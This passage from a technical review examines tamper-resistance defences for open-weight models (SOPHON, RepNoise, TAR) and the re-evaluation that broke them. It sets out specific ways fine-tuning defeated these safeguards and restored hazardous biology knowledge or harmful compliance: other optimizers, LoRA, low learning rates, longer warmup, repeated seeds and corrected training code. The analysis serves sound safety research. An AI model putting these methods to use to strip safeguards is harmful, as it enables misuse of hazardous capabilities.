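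Simply reversing the usual classification loss, cross-entropy, made this training unstable. The gradient of cross-entropy, the predicted probability minus the correct answer, grows as the model gets worse, so a developer who pushes the model towards worse answers takes ever larger steps, and several runs diverged. Deng and colleagues therefore designed losses whose gradients shrink as the model fails:

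| Loss | Formula for one example | What minimising it does |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse cross-entropy | −log(1 − ŷ), with ŷ the probability of the right class | Drives the right class's probability to 0 |
| Divergence from uniform | −(1/C) Σᵢ log(C ŷᵢ), with C classes and ŷᵢ the probability of class i | Makes all classes equally likely |
| Denial of service, for diffusion models | ‖f(xₜ, t)‖² | Makes the model predict no noise |

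The first loss needs labelled data and blocks one classification task, while the second needs only images and blocks every classification task on those images. A diffusion model generates pictures by repeatedly predicting and removing noise, so a model f that always predicts zero noise cannot remove noise from the picture xₜ at any stage t.

In the main test, they pre-trained a classifier on ten easy categories of photographs and tried to prevent it from being fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. After all the weights were fine-tuned for 20 epochs (passes through the data, 5,000 steps in total), the unprotected model reached 84.8% accuracy and the protected one 15.2%. A network trained from scratch reached 62.7%. Protection lowered accuracy on the original task from 99.6% to 96.2%. The method also worked on four other image datasets and four other network designs, with accuracies between 8.8% and 19.6%.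 For a diffusion model blocked from generating faces, the error after 20 epochs was 0.705, compared with 0.479 for training from scratch.

These results came from fine-tuning with Momentum, a version of SGD that accumulates past gradients. Other optimizers were considerably more successful:

| Optimizer | Unprotected, 20 epochs | From scratch, 20 epochs | Protected, 20 epochs | Protected, 50 epochs |
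|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 85.0% | 62.2% | 10.6% | Not reported |
| Nesterov | 84.9% | 62.6% | 10.4% | Not reported |
| Adagrad | 84.6% | 64.2% | 22.2% | 49.8% |
| Adadelta | 87.3% | 64.4% | 56.4% | 78.8% |
| Adam | 89.9% | 63.5% | 50.2% | 75.6% |

The last three optimizers adjust the step size separately for each weight. Training simulated fine-tuning with Adam, yet the protection against Adam wore off. Accuracy was still 10.0% after 10 epochs, or 2,500 steps, but rose to 50.2% over the next 10 epochs. Resistance learned from 50-step attacks held against attacks many times longer, but failed within the range of attack lengths Deng and colleagues tested.

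The paper describes the 50-epoch results as slightly better than training from scratch, for about ten times the effort. This description understates the gain, which was more than ten percentage points with Adam and Adadelta. The reviewers who accepted the paper for a 2024 security conference noted that any improvement over training from scratch is a partial success for the attacker.

At the highest learning rate tested, 10⁻², the protected model averaged 39.2% after 20 epochs and the unprotected one 41.9%. Both averages had standard deviations above 30 points across five runs, so some runs must have stayed near 10% while others did far better. Deng and colleagues dismissed this rate as too large for fine-tuning either model. But an attacker needs only one good run, and at this rate the protection made little difference to the average.

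### RepNoise: noise in place of simulated attacks

In *Representation Noising* (2024), Rosati, Wehner and colleagues considered meta-learning too computationally demanding for large language models and hard to interpret. Their method, RepNoise, tries to remove the information that fine-tuning would build on, without simulating fine-tuning. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) nevertheless discusses RepNoise alongside Henderson and colleagues' work because both concern what an attacker can recover from the weights.

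RepNoise minimises a loss with three terms:

L = L_harmless + α D(Z, noise) − β L_harmful

The first term keeps the model good at predicting harmless text, and the last makes it worse at predicting harmful text. In the middle term, Z is the model's activations on harmful text, and D is the distance between their distribution and Gaussian noise. The method applies this term at every layer. If the activations were noise, they would contain no information about the harmful text for later layers to use.

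That argument applies to the model at release, but fine-tuning can change the layers that produce the activations. For example, the one-weight model that Rosati published with other colleagues in 2026 contains no information about the answer, yet it learns the task in one step.

The main experiments used Llama-2-7b-chat, a model of 7 billion parameters trained to refuse harmful requests. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned it on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful questions with compliant answers, at three learning rates, and used a separate classifier to score its answers from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The score started at 0.05 and rose to between 0.47 and 0.74 for the ordinary model, but only to between 0.08 and 0.13 with RepNoise. The defence barely affected general ability, lowering the MMLU score from 46% to 45%. The protected model also learned five harmless tasks as well as the ordinary one did,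 so the defence hadn't made it untrainable.

For these headline figures, RepNoise trained on the same examples that the attacker used. It also held up when the attack used unseen examples or unseen types of harm from the same dataset. But it failed against 100 questions from a different dataset of harmful requests, which left the score at 0.74, compared with 0.06 for the same attack with 100 questions from the original dataset. Both attacks started from a lower learning rate than any in the main experiments, so the defence can fail even without a high learning rate.

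Rosati and colleagues did warn that higher learning rates and more data can defeat the method, and they call this its primary limitation. At a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, just under four times the highest in the main experiments, the score reached 0.74 with 10,000 examples. Fine-tuning at 5 × 10⁻⁴ often ruined the text of both the ordinary and the protected model, but the successful attack used a lower rate. At the highest of the original rates, a second pass through the data was enough to defeat the method. With one alternative random seed, the score after the strongest of the original attacks was 0.75 instead of 0.11.

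Some of the low scores also came from models that no longer wrote fluent text. At two intermediate learning rates, the protected Llama model scored 0.00 because fine-tuning had destroyed its fluency, while the ordinary model remained fluent. Several smaller models protected with RepNoise also lost their fluency. This counts as resistance to that attack, but it is weak evidence of resistance to others, because gentler training might have restored the harmful behaviour and left the model fluent.

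### Whether the tests could reveal masking

The table compares the attacks that each method prepared for with the attacks its developers then ran.

| Method | Simulated in training | Tried in testing |
|---|---|---|
| MLAC | 0, 4 or 16 gradient steps on the blocked task | Searches of 50 runs over learning rate, batch size, frozen layers and number of steps (up to 1,000); the search did not vary the optimizer |
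| SOPHON | 50 steps of Adam; learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻²; batch sizes from 50 to 250; original or new final layer | Five optimizers; learning rates from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻²; batch sizes from 50 to 250; all weights or only the final layer; 20 epochs, or 50 with three of the optimizers; a preliminary test of LoRA |
| RepNoise | None | Adam with 10% warmup and a cosine schedule (a smooth decay); main tests at 3, 6 and 8 × 10⁻⁵, with further rates in additional tests; 1,000 or 10,000 examples; AdamW in the test with a different dataset |

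MLAC was tested with the most systematic search for good settings, which would probably have exposed a defence that depended on one badly chosen learning rate. But its main result, that the blocked model learns like a randomly initialised one, fits two explanations equally well. MLAC may have destroyed the relevant knowledge gained in pre-training, or it may have left that knowledge in place and made it hard for fine-tuning to use. Henderson and colleagues could have distinguished between the two by fine-tuning the blocked model on unrelated text, then checking whether its advantage over a random network returned.

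SOPHON's results are easier to interpret because the protected model did much worse after fine-tuning than a network trained from scratch, which reached 62.7%. Missing knowledge cannot explain the gap, because the network trained from scratch started with none. Something in the protected weights must have been obstructing the optimizer. Adam and Adadelta eventually got past the obstruction and ended well above training from scratch, which suggests that useful features from pre-training had survived.

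The results at the lowest learning rates support the same conclusion, because the protected model's accuracy stayed between 0.9% and 1.4%, far below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. A classifier can hardly avoid the right answer so consistently unless it can still tell the classes apart. Training with the inverse cross-entropy loss would encourage this behaviour.

It is less clear whether the obstruction was masking or slowed convergence. Adam and Adadelta both needed thousands of extra steps, which fits slowed convergence. The wide variation between runs with Adagrad and at the highest learning rate fits masking better, since it suggests that some runs escaped a trap and others did not. Deng and colleagues didn't report longer runs with Momentum, so their main result could be either. Their tests were broad enough to rule out the removal of knowledge, but did not include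 a gradient-free attack or fine-tuning on unrelated data to distinguish masking from slowed convergence.

A similar comparison undermines the explanation for RepNoise. Rosati and colleagues also fine-tuned a randomly initialised network on 10,000 harmful examples, and it scored between 0.82 and 0.86, far above RepNoise's 0.12 or 0.13. They set this control aside because the random network was only imitating the training text. But removing information from a model would not by itself stop it from learning to imitate that text too. Their measurements of the activations are also hard to reconcile with removal. They trained a simple classifier to detect harmful text from the activations, and with the settings used for the main results, its average accuracy was only 0.003 lower than on the ordinary model. This shows that the activations were far from pure noise, though it doesn't prove that the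 model kept the ability to write harmful text, which is harder than detecting it.

The main attacks on RepNoise were too similar to one another to reveal gradient masking. All used the same optimizer, schedule and warmup, and the highest learning rate was less than three times the lowest. The additional tests varied more and broke the defence with a higher learning rate, a longer run, a new dataset and a new seed. In December 2024, an independent re-evaluation found that repeating the fine-tuning could by itself break the defence.

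## August 2024: Tampering Attack Resistance and what it was reported to withstand

MLAC had protected a very small language model, and SOPHON had protected image models. In August 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues released Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which applies the same two loops to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model with 8 billion parameters. They first claimed that its safeguards could withstand thousands of steps of fine-tuning, and they tested it with 28 attacks. Qi and colleagues then re-tested the method. In the final version of the paper, from February 2025, Tamirisa and colleagues claimed resistance to hundreds of steps and reported 26 attacks. In biology, the main test, TAR stopped one kind of fine-tuning almost completely but barely hindered some others.

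### An ordinary safeguard, then simulated attacks

TAR has two stages. The first gives the model an ordinary safeguard, which need not resist fine-tuning, and the second trains the model to keep that safeguard under attack. For hazardous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues used an unlearning method of their own as the first stage, called Random Mapping. It assigns a fixed random vector to every token and trains the model so that, on hazardous text, its activations at each position line up with the vector for the token there:

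minimise E[1 − |cos(h(x), r(x))|] + L_LM(retain text)

Here h(x) stands for the activations on a hazardous text x, r(x) for the random vectors, and L_LM for the usual loss for predicting text. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way. If this training succeeded completely, the activations at each position would depend only on the token there, so the model could not use the rest of the sentence. Random Mapping resembles RepNoise and has the same weakness. On its own, it reduced WMDP-Bio accuracy to 27.3%, but attacks raised accuracy to 61.6% on average.

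The second stage works as follows:

1. Start from the weights θ₀ that the first stage produced.
2. Draw a batch of hazardous text that the simulated attacks do not train on.
3. Pick an attack from a list and use it to fine-tune a copy of the current weights.
4. Measure how well the defence held on the batch from step 2, using a tamper-resistance loss L_TR, and compute its gradient.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for K attacks and average the gradients. Call the result g_TR.
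6. Draw a batch of harmless text and compute the gradient g_retain of a second loss, which measures damage to the model's other abilities.
7. Discard the attacked copies and update the original weights with both gradients: θᵢ = θᵢ₋₁ − η(λ_TR g_TR + λ_retain g_retain).
8. Return to step 2. After 750 rounds, release the final weights.

Together these steps approximately solve

minimise over θ: λ_TR E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain L_retain(θ)

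where E is the average over simulated attacks. The retain loss has two parts:

L_retain(θ) = E[L_LM(θ, x) + ‖h_θ(x) − h_θ₀(x)‖²]

The first part keeps the model good at predicting harmless text x. The second penalises any change in the model's activations on that text relative to their values at the start of this stage.

The two λ factors set the balance between resistance and usefulness. For biology, Tamirisa and colleagues used λ_TR = 4 and λ_retain = 1. With λ_TR = 1, the model scored 62.5% on general knowledge and averaged 39.9% on WMDP-Bio after attacks. Raising λ_TR to 4 increased resistance, lowering the WMDP-Bio average by 4.7 points to 35.2%, but it also lowered the general knowledge score by 7.8 points to 54.7%.

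### Making the simulated attacks affordable

Computing the gradient in step 4 exactly for a 64-step attack would mean multiplying 64 matrices of the form (I − αH), each with 8 billion rows, even if the attack used plain gradient descent. Tamirisa and colleagues avoid it by writing the attack as a displacement:

attack(θ) = θ + d(θ)

Tampering Attack Resistance treats d, the change an attack makes to the weights, as a constant when computing the gradient. This technique, called a straight-through estimator, amounts to the first-order shortcut from MAML. It assumes that the next attack will move the updated weights the same distance in the same direction.

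The assumption is reasonable for short attacks and small updates, but it fails when an attack would reach the same solution even after the starting weights are changed. Because the shortcut ignores curvature, TAR does not explicitly optimise for misleading gradients. It favours any starting weights from which the simulated attacks fail, which can include weights with misleading gradients.

Because running K separate attacks for every update would still be far too slow, each round runs a single 64-step attack and treats the weights after each step as the end of a separate attack, which gives 64 attacks of different lengths. To save more time, the training computes the tamper-resistance loss at only some of these points, for example every fourth. The second stage takes 750 attacks, or 48,000 simulated steps, which Tamirisa and colleagues ran on eight large GPUs.

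The saving makes the attacks less varied, because all those used for one update share an optimizer, a learning rate and a data order, and differ only in when they stop.

### Why the attacker's loss has to stay flat

MLAC's outer loop raised the attacker's loss, the cross-entropy −log p, where p is the probability of the correct next token. Tamirisa and colleagues capped this loss to keep training from diverging, but it still rose only at the start of each simulated attack, and they wanted it to stay high throughout.

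They therefore replaced cross-entropy with the entropy of the model's predictions, which the outer loop tries to make as large as possible:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

The sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. Entropy is low when the model is confident and reaches its maximum when all tokens are equally likely. Llama 3's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so the maximum is log(128,256), or about 11.76. A model at this maximum gives every correct token a probability of 1/128,256, so the attacker's cross-entropy is also about 11.76.

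With this loss, the outer loop eventually maximized entropy at every step of the simulated attacks, so the attacker's loss stayed flat and high. In an October 2024 talk on the work of Tamirisa and colleagues, Mantas Mazeika, one of the project's leaders, said the outer loop was also more stable. He called it "crazy and surprising" that this worked at all on large language models.

The entropy target, however, favors a model that considers all 128,256 tokens equally likely, and such a model has lost its grammar as well as its knowledge of biology. The outer loop therefore searches for weights from which fine-tuning on biology text wrecks the model, rather than weights from which it produces a competent model that is ignorant of biology. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that where their attacks failed, the attacked models also did poorly on general knowledge.

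### The attacks used in training and in testing

For biology, the second stage simulated six attacks, which combined three choices of text with two learning rates. The first text was a set of passages about cell biology from the Pile, a large public text collection, and the second was a separate biology dataset called Camel. The third choice began with retain-set text and switched to the Pile passages, on average two-thirds of the way through. The tests varied more settings:

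| Setting | Six simulated attacks | 26 test attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 64 | 500 (in the first release, 1,000 or 5,000) |
| Optimizer | AdamW | AdamW, schedule-free AdamW, Adadelta, SGD with Nesterov momentum |
| Learning rate | 2 × 10⁻⁵ or 4 × 10⁻⁵ | The same two, and 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Schedule | No warmup | No warmup, 30 steps of warmup, or SGDR |
| Batch size | 64 | 32, 64 or 128 |
| Weights trained | All | All, or LoRA |
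| Text | Pile biology, Camel biology, or retain text then Pile biology | Pile biology, retain text, a mixture of both, or biology text unseen in training |

Schedule-free AdamW is a variant that does without a planned learning-rate schedule. SGDR repeatedly lowers the learning rate and then resets it.

These 26 attacks were a much broader test than RepNoise had faced, but most changed only one of the settings used in training. Twenty of the 26 used the same Pile biology passages as the simulated attacks, and only two used biology text that was new to the defence. None combined LoRA with a different optimizer, or the lower learning rate with different text.

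Tamirisa and colleagues also chose the test attacks while developing the method. They settled on many of them early on and added others when they found attacks that broke an intermediate version. This is good practice for finding weaknesses, but once a developer has changed a defence to stop a particular attack, that attack's failure is poor evidence of how the defence will perform against untried attacks.

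### Results on hazardous knowledge

WMDP also has chemistry and cybersecurity parts, and Tamirisa and colleagues trained a separate model for each subject. They tested the chemistry and cybersecurity models with 24 attacks rather than 26, because they had no equally good unseen text for either subject. The general knowledge scores in the table come from MMLU, excluding subjects related to the one they tried to remove.

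| | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, undefended model | 70.5% | 47.8% | 46.4% |
| WMDP, TAR before attack | 28.1% | 28.4% | 23.6% |
| WMDP, TAR after attack, average | 35.2% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| WMDP, TAR after the most successful attack | 68% | 38% | 36% |
| WMDP after attack, best of four other unlearning methods, average | 61.3% | 44.3% | 41.3% |
| General knowledge, undefended model | 67.3% | 68.2% | 68.2% |
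| General knowledge, TAR before attack | 54.7% | 56.5% | 60.7% |

On average, TAR did far better than the four other methods (RMU, the earlier method LLMU, and two simple baselines), but it lowered general knowledge scores by 7.5 to 12.6 points. Tamirisa and colleagues also adapted MLAC and SOPHON to the same model. The MLAC version averaged 50.6% on WMDP-Bio after attacks. The SOPHON version scored only 27.2% on general knowledge, which made it useless.

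An attacker can choose the method that works best, though, and in biology the best attack brought the score to within three points of the undefended model's. In chemistry and cybersecurity, the best attack regained only about half of the undefended model's advantage over guessing. Each score is an average over three runs with different random seeds, so the best single run may have scored higher.

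Hardly any of the individual biology results are close to the 35.2% average. They fall into two groups, as the scores for each pair of attacks show. The two attacks in each pair used the two simulated learning rates, except in the row for the lower rate, where only one attack had warmup.

| What changed, apart from the longer run | WMDP-Bio after the two attacks |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 25%, 25% |
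| Retain-set text | 24%, 24% |
| Unseen biology text | 24%, 24% |
| Biology text, then retain-set text | 30%, 28% |
| Batches of 32 | 25%, 28% |
| Batches of 128 | 26%, 24% |
| 30 steps of warmup | 25%, 25% |
| Schedule-free AdamW | 25%, 28% |
| SGD with Nesterov momentum | 24%, 25% |
| Adadelta | 43%, 44% |
| SGDR schedule | 53%, 52% |
| Learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 60%, 61% |
| LoRA | 68%, 62% |

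The 16 attacks in the first eight rows all failed. They trained all the weights with AdamW or its schedule-free variant, at the simulated learning rates and without SGDR. The other ten attacks changed the optimizer, the schedule, the learning rate or the training method. Eight of them recovered a substantial part of the lost accuracy, and the two that did not used SGD.

A model's resistance to a single optimizer can be weak evidence of tamper resistance. LLMU, which is not trained against attacks, scored 27% and 30% after the two SGD attacks but between 55% and 72% after all the others. It would have looked almost as tamper-resistant as TAR if it had been tested with SGD alone.

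Tamirisa and colleagues name LoRA and learning rates outside the training range as weaknesses, which they attribute to the choice of attacks simulated in training. Both are ordinary choices for an attacker. The first release had already stated that TAR did not resist LoRA. LoRA brought the TAR model to 62% and 68%, while the four other unlearning methods reached 69% to 72% under the same attacks, so TAR's extra training gained only a few points against LoRA.

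The result at the lower learning rate is harder to reconcile with genuine resistance. These attacks used the same text, optimizer and number of steps as others that failed, but a tenth or a twentieth of the learning rate. The model reached 60% or 61% in 500 steps, not far below the 65% to 68% that the four other methods reached under the same attacks. Changing the learning rate would not have helped if the model had lost its knowledge and the Pile passages could not teach it again. If the defence simply slowed learning down, a lower rate should have made it slower still. High curvature around the released weights would explain the result, because it would throw long steps off course but not short ones. Since an ordinary learning rate restores nearly normal progress, this is gradient masking rather than slowed convergence. The success of SGDR may have the same cause, because its schedule repeatedly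 passes through low learning rates.

Tamirisa and colleagues also used the lower rate to show that people can still fine-tune the model for harmless purposes. They trained the biology model on economics texts at 2 × 10⁻⁶, and its accuracy on economics questions rose from 59.7% to 64.7%. WMDP-Bio accuracy rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%, so the unrelated training did not bring the biology knowledge back. This is weak evidence against masking, because unrelated training can restore masked knowledge but does not always do so. A developer can hardly exclude this learning rate from a claim of resistance, because ordinary users would need it.

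### Results on refusal

TAR did less to protect refusals. The simulated attacks fine-tuned the model on harmful answers, and the outer loop used direct preference optimization (DPO), a loss that falls as refusals become more probable relative to harmful answers. By the end of training, the attacked copies still favored the refusal nearly every time. Tamirisa and colleagues then ran five test attacks, each making ten passes through 541 harmful conversations from another dataset, or about 170 to 340 steps depending on the batch size.

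They measured the results with HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests combined with techniques for getting around refusals. The ordinary Llama model complied with 14.7% of these before the attacks and 72.5% afterwards. The TAR model complied with 31.4% before and 63.9% afterwards, and its score on a test of conversational ability dropped from 8.1 to 6.3. TAR made the model easier to misuse as released and only somewhat harder to misuse after fine-tuning. They tested RepNoise on an older Llama model, which complied with 74.5% after the attacks.

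All five attacks trained every weight with AdamW, at learning rates within the simulated range, so the optimizer settings cannot explain why these attacks succeeded when the simulated ones had failed. The new dataset and the longer runs are more likely reasons. The tamper-resistance training was also much lighter than for biology, with 100 rounds instead of 750 and a λ_TR of 0.1 instead of 4, so more of it might have helped.

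### The plateau beyond 64 steps

Long attacks provide the best evidence that TAR learned something general. Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned the biology model for 1,000 steps, over 15 times the length of the simulated attacks, at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. The attacker's loss never fell below 7 and stopped falling after step 200. On a model treated with LLMU, the same attack took under 20 steps to bring the loss down to the level at which knowledge usually returns.

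This plateau became higher and lasted longer as Tamirisa and colleagues lengthened the attacks simulated in training from 8 steps to 16, 32 and 64. This rules out the possibility that the attack was too weak to train any model, and it suggests that a developer can get longer protection by using more compute. MLAC's protection had also lasted far longer than its simulated attacks.

The height of the plateau is harder to explain by lost knowledge. A loss of 7 means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 1 in 1,100. Most words in a biology paper are ordinary English, and a model that knew no biology would still predict them much better than that. The entropy also stayed close to its maximum of 11.76 for about the first 200 steps, so the attacked model was treating almost all tokens as equally likely. The fine-tuning had destroyed the model's general ability to predict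 text and could not restore it.

This also makes the extrapolation from 64 steps to 1,000 less impressive. If the first few dozen steps break the model, the defence doesn't have to do anything more to stop the rest. Such a plateau can last a long time and still give no protection against an attack that avoids the early damage, as the attacks with the lower learning rate may have done.

A version of TAR that Tamirisa and colleagues trained without the Random Mapping stage also supports this reading. It scored 47.3% on WMDP-Bio before any attack and averaged 35.5% afterwards, practically the same as the full method. This version clearly still held some of the knowledge before the attacks, which were meant to restore the rest but lowered its average score. Its resistance therefore cannot have come from absent knowledge.

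In the first release, Tamirisa and colleagues reported a score of 46.9% after attacks for the version without Random Mapping, compared with 31.3% for the full method, and concluded that Random Mapping was important for resistance. In the final figures, Random Mapping lowers the score only before an attack.

### Whether resistance spreads to new attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues expect that developers can easily repair weaknesses by adding the successful attacks to the training list. They had done this once. Intermediate versions of TAR had failed against attacks that mixed biology text with retain-set text, so they added a 64-step attack of this type. They then compared models trained with and without it:

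| | Without the added attack | With the added attack |
|---|---|---|
| Two 500-step attacks of the same type | 58.7% | 29.7% |
| All 26 attacks | 44.9% | 35.2% |
| The other 24 attacks (calculated from the rows above) | 43.8% | 35.7% |

Accuracy fell by 29 points under the mixed-text attacks and by an average of about 8 points under the other 24. The added resistance therefore extended to the other attacks, but it was much weaker there than against the attack added to training. It also wasn't limited to the exact procedure used in training, since the simulated attack began with retain-set text, while the test attack spent 40% of its steps on biology text before switching to retain-set text.

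The average improvement of 8 points may come from large changes in a few attacks. In the final biology results, most scores are either close to 25% or above 50%. If the earlier model's scores were split the same way, the total improvement would correspond to five or six attacks changing from success to failure, with the rest unchanged. Tamirisa and colleagues do not give the earlier model's score for each attack, so readers cannot tell which attacks account for the improvement or whether they resembled the added one.

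Comparing the three subjects provides a rough second test, because the simulated attacks included the lower learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ for chemistry but not for biology or cybersecurity. At this rate, the chemistry model held at 27% and 30% and the cybersecurity model at 25% and 26%, while the biology model failed. The same attacks restored models treated with each of the four other unlearning methods to at least 42% on cybersecurity, so the attacks were strong enough to work. TAR can therefore resist a learning rate outside its training range, but it did so in only one of the two subjects tested this way, and the published results do not explain why.

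LoRA is the more important case for an actual release, and Tamirisa and colleagues did not report adding it to the simulated attacks. Even if they had, and the scores of 62% and 68% had fallen to chance, it would still be unclear how the new model performed against the next unfamiliar method. A developer also has to finish the list of attacks before releasing the weights, since later repairs do not reach copies already downloaded.

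## December 2024: the re-evaluation of TAR and RepNoise

In December 2024, Qi and colleagues reported that small changes to the original attacks could break both TAR and RepNoise. They picked these two defences because both papers stated clearly which attacks the defence should withstand and when it could fail. The team included Nicholas Carlini, one of the three researchers who described obfuscated gradients in 2018, and Peter Henderson, who had led the work on MLAC. The team attacked the developers' released models and mostly kept to the kinds of fine-tuning that the developers claimed their defences could resist.

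### Repeating the same attack

The order of the training data normally depends on a random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a run. The published RepNoise code did not shuffle the data, and it always chose the most likely next token when the model answered a question, so repeating an attack gave the same score every time. Qi and colleagues turned on shuffling, changed nothing else, and ran each attack five times.

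Rosati and colleagues' published scores fell within the range of the new ones but came from a single data order. At learning rates of 6 × 10⁻⁵ and 8 × 10⁻⁵, two of the three rates in the main experiments, the most successful of the five attack runs made the protected model almost as harmful as an ordinary Llama model after the same attack. Rosati and colleagues had encountered the problem themselves when another seed gave a score of 0.75 instead of 0.11.

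For TAR, Qi and colleagues repeated three of the original attacks on the biology model. All three trained every weight with AdamW for 1,000 steps on the Pile biology passages, at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. The undefended model scores about 71% on WMDP-Bio.

| Attack | WMDP-Bio score first reported | Best of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Batches of 32, constant learning rate | Near chance | Above 60% |
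| Batches of 64, constant learning rate | About 45% | Above 60% |
| Batches of 64, 30 steps of warmup | Near chance | Above 60% |

The reported scores were again within the range of the five runs. Repeating an attack takes little effort compared with developing a new one. If an attack works one time in five, an attacker has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts and an 89% chance in ten.

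The spread between runs is also evidence about the kind of resistance. Shuffling changes the order of the passages but not their content, so if the model lacked the knowledge, every run would have about the same facts to learn from. Slowed convergence would normally delay all the runs by a similar amount. When some runs recover most of the lost accuracy and others recover none, chance probably determines whether an attack gets past an obstacle.

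In an MIT master's thesis, *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Zhang (2025) found the same inconsistency. Zhang attacked TAR with both full fine-tuning and parameter-efficient methods, the family that includes LoRA. TAR made the model harder to tamper with than one without safeguards, but the same attack succeeded under some initializations and failed under others. Zhang calls this a critical security risk because a single successful run is enough for misuse.

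### Changing the training software

Qi and colleagues then replaced the developers' training code with Hugging Face's standard fine-tuning program. With this program, attacks on RepNoise succeeded more consistently, and the protected model became as vulnerable as the ordinary one.

They also found three faults in the original RepNoise experiments:

- The attack's loss counted every token, including the question and the padding (filler that makes all examples in a batch equally long). The attack therefore spent part of its training on predicting filler.
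- The questions used for testing overlapped heavily with those used to train and attack the defence. Of the test items, 75.3% also appeared in the other two sets.
- The dataset contains some questions several times, with different answers and conflicting safety labels. The code selected examples by their individual labels, which may have let unsuitable ones in.

The new program computed the loss only on the answers. Qi and colleagues also used random sampling to generate the model's answers during testing, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed. The original code had made an ordinary Llama model harmful despite the faulty loss. RepNoise may therefore have made the model more sensitive to the quality of the attack, which is a much weaker property than resistance to fine-tuning.

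Both the defence and the attack had used many of the test questions in training, which could have distorted the comparison in either direction. Qi and colleagues therefore built new, non-overlapping sets of 4,986 examples for the attack and 699 questions for the test. They again found no significant difference between the protected model and the ordinary one after fine-tuning.

The Hugging Face program also made attacks on TAR more stable and more successful. The faulty loss cannot explain this result, because Qi and colleagues computed the loss on all tokens except padding, as the original method did. They did not identify which difference between the two programs mattered.

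### A longer warmup

In their next test, Qi and colleagues changed only the learning-rate schedule. The original attack with warmup raised the rate to 2 × 10⁻⁵ over 30 steps and then held it there. The new one took 100 steps to reach the same rate and then lowered it along a cosine curve. The attack had succeeded in only some runs with the original schedule, but with the new one it consistently restored most of the lost WMDP-Bio accuracy. Using the Hugging Face program improved the results further.

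Both attacks ran for 1,000 steps with batches of 64 and needed about 8.8 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations each, so the new schedule succeeded without more compute. Qi and colleagues also confirmed that LoRA largely breaks TAR, as TAR's developers had reported.

To find out why the original schedule was unreliable, Qi and colleagues plotted the loss and the gradient norm (the gradient's overall size) during training. With the original settings, the gradient was extremely large in the first few steps, and the loss shot up. The plot's loss axis runs to 50, while a model that considers every token equally likely has a loss of 11.76. If the spike rose far above 11.76, the damaged model was confidently predicting the wrong tokens. With the longer warmup, the spike largely disappeared and the loss fell smoothly towards zero.

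The WMDP-Bio score is better evidence of whether the model regained its knowledge of biology than a loss near zero on the training passages. The attack went through those same 6,046 passages more than ten times, so the low loss could come from memorisation.

The warmup must have removed the spike, since the cosine decay does not begin until step 100. The decay may still have helped later in training, and the experiment cannot separate its effect on the final score from the warmup's.

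The longer warmup also reached the full learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. This rate had caused trouble at the start, but by step 100 the model could train at it without the loss surging. This suggests that the obstacle lies close to the released weights and that a short period of training at lower learning rates moves the model past it.

### How gentle the start has to be

With a linear warmup, the learning rate at the first step is the peak rate divided by the number of warmup steps, which is about 6.7 × 10⁻⁷ for a 30-step warmup and 2 × 10⁻⁷ for a 100-step warmup. Some programs start at zero, which shifts these values by one step. For comparison, Tamirisa and colleagues had also run attacks at a constant 2 × 10⁻⁶.

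| | No warmup | 30 steps of warmup | 100 steps of warmup | Constant low rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate at step 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Rate at step 10 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Sum of the rates over steps 1 to 30 | 6 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Outcome | Varied between runs | Varied between runs | Consistent recovery | 60% after 500 steps |

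The sum of the learning rates over the first 30 steps separates the successful attacks from the unreliable ones, but the size of the first step does not. The constant low rate starts three times higher than the 30-step warmup, yet it restored most of the accuracy, while the 30-step warmup was unreliable. The sum is only a rough measure of how far the weights can move, but it suggests that the learning rate has to stay low for a few dozen steps and that the 30-step warmup raises it too soon.

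None of the six attacks simulated in TAR's biology training used warmup, in which the learning rate starts low and rises gradually. The outer loop therefore optimized the weights only against attacks that start at the full learning rate.

### What the large gradients do

Qi and colleagues suspect that the large gradients cause large, unintended changes to the weights, which break the model. They present this only as a suspicion, and the way AdamW works complicates it. In plain gradient descent, a gradient 1,000 times larger produces a step 1,000 times larger. AdamW instead divides each weight's average gradient by the square root of its average squared gradient. At the first step, each average contains only one gradient, so the update is

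Δθᵢ ≈ −η gᵢ / √(gᵢ²) = −η × sign(gᵢ)

where gᵢ is the gradient for weight i and η the learning rate. (This leaves out weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly, and a small constant that prevents division by zero.) Every weight moves by about η, whether its gradient is large or small, so a large gradient norm does not by itself mean a large step.

The effect of such a step on the loss is approximately

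ΔL ≈ −η Σ|gᵢ| + ½ η² sᵀHs

where H contains the second derivatives of the loss and s is the step's direction, with an entry of +1 or −1 for each weight. The first term is the improvement that the gradient promises. Large gradients make this term bigger, so on their own they would make the loss fall faster. Only the second term, which depends on curvature, can make the loss rise. It grows with the square of the learning rate. Reducing η from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁷ makes the promised improvement 100 times smaller but the damage from curvature 10,000 times smaller.

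High curvature around the released weights would therefore explain both why the loss jumps and why a gentler start prevents it. The large gradients could then partly result from the first steps overshooting, rather than being the original cause of the jump. The approximation holds only for short steps, so it can explain how a spike begins but not how high it goes. Measuring the curvature directly, or the size of the updates, would test this better than measuring the gradient norm.

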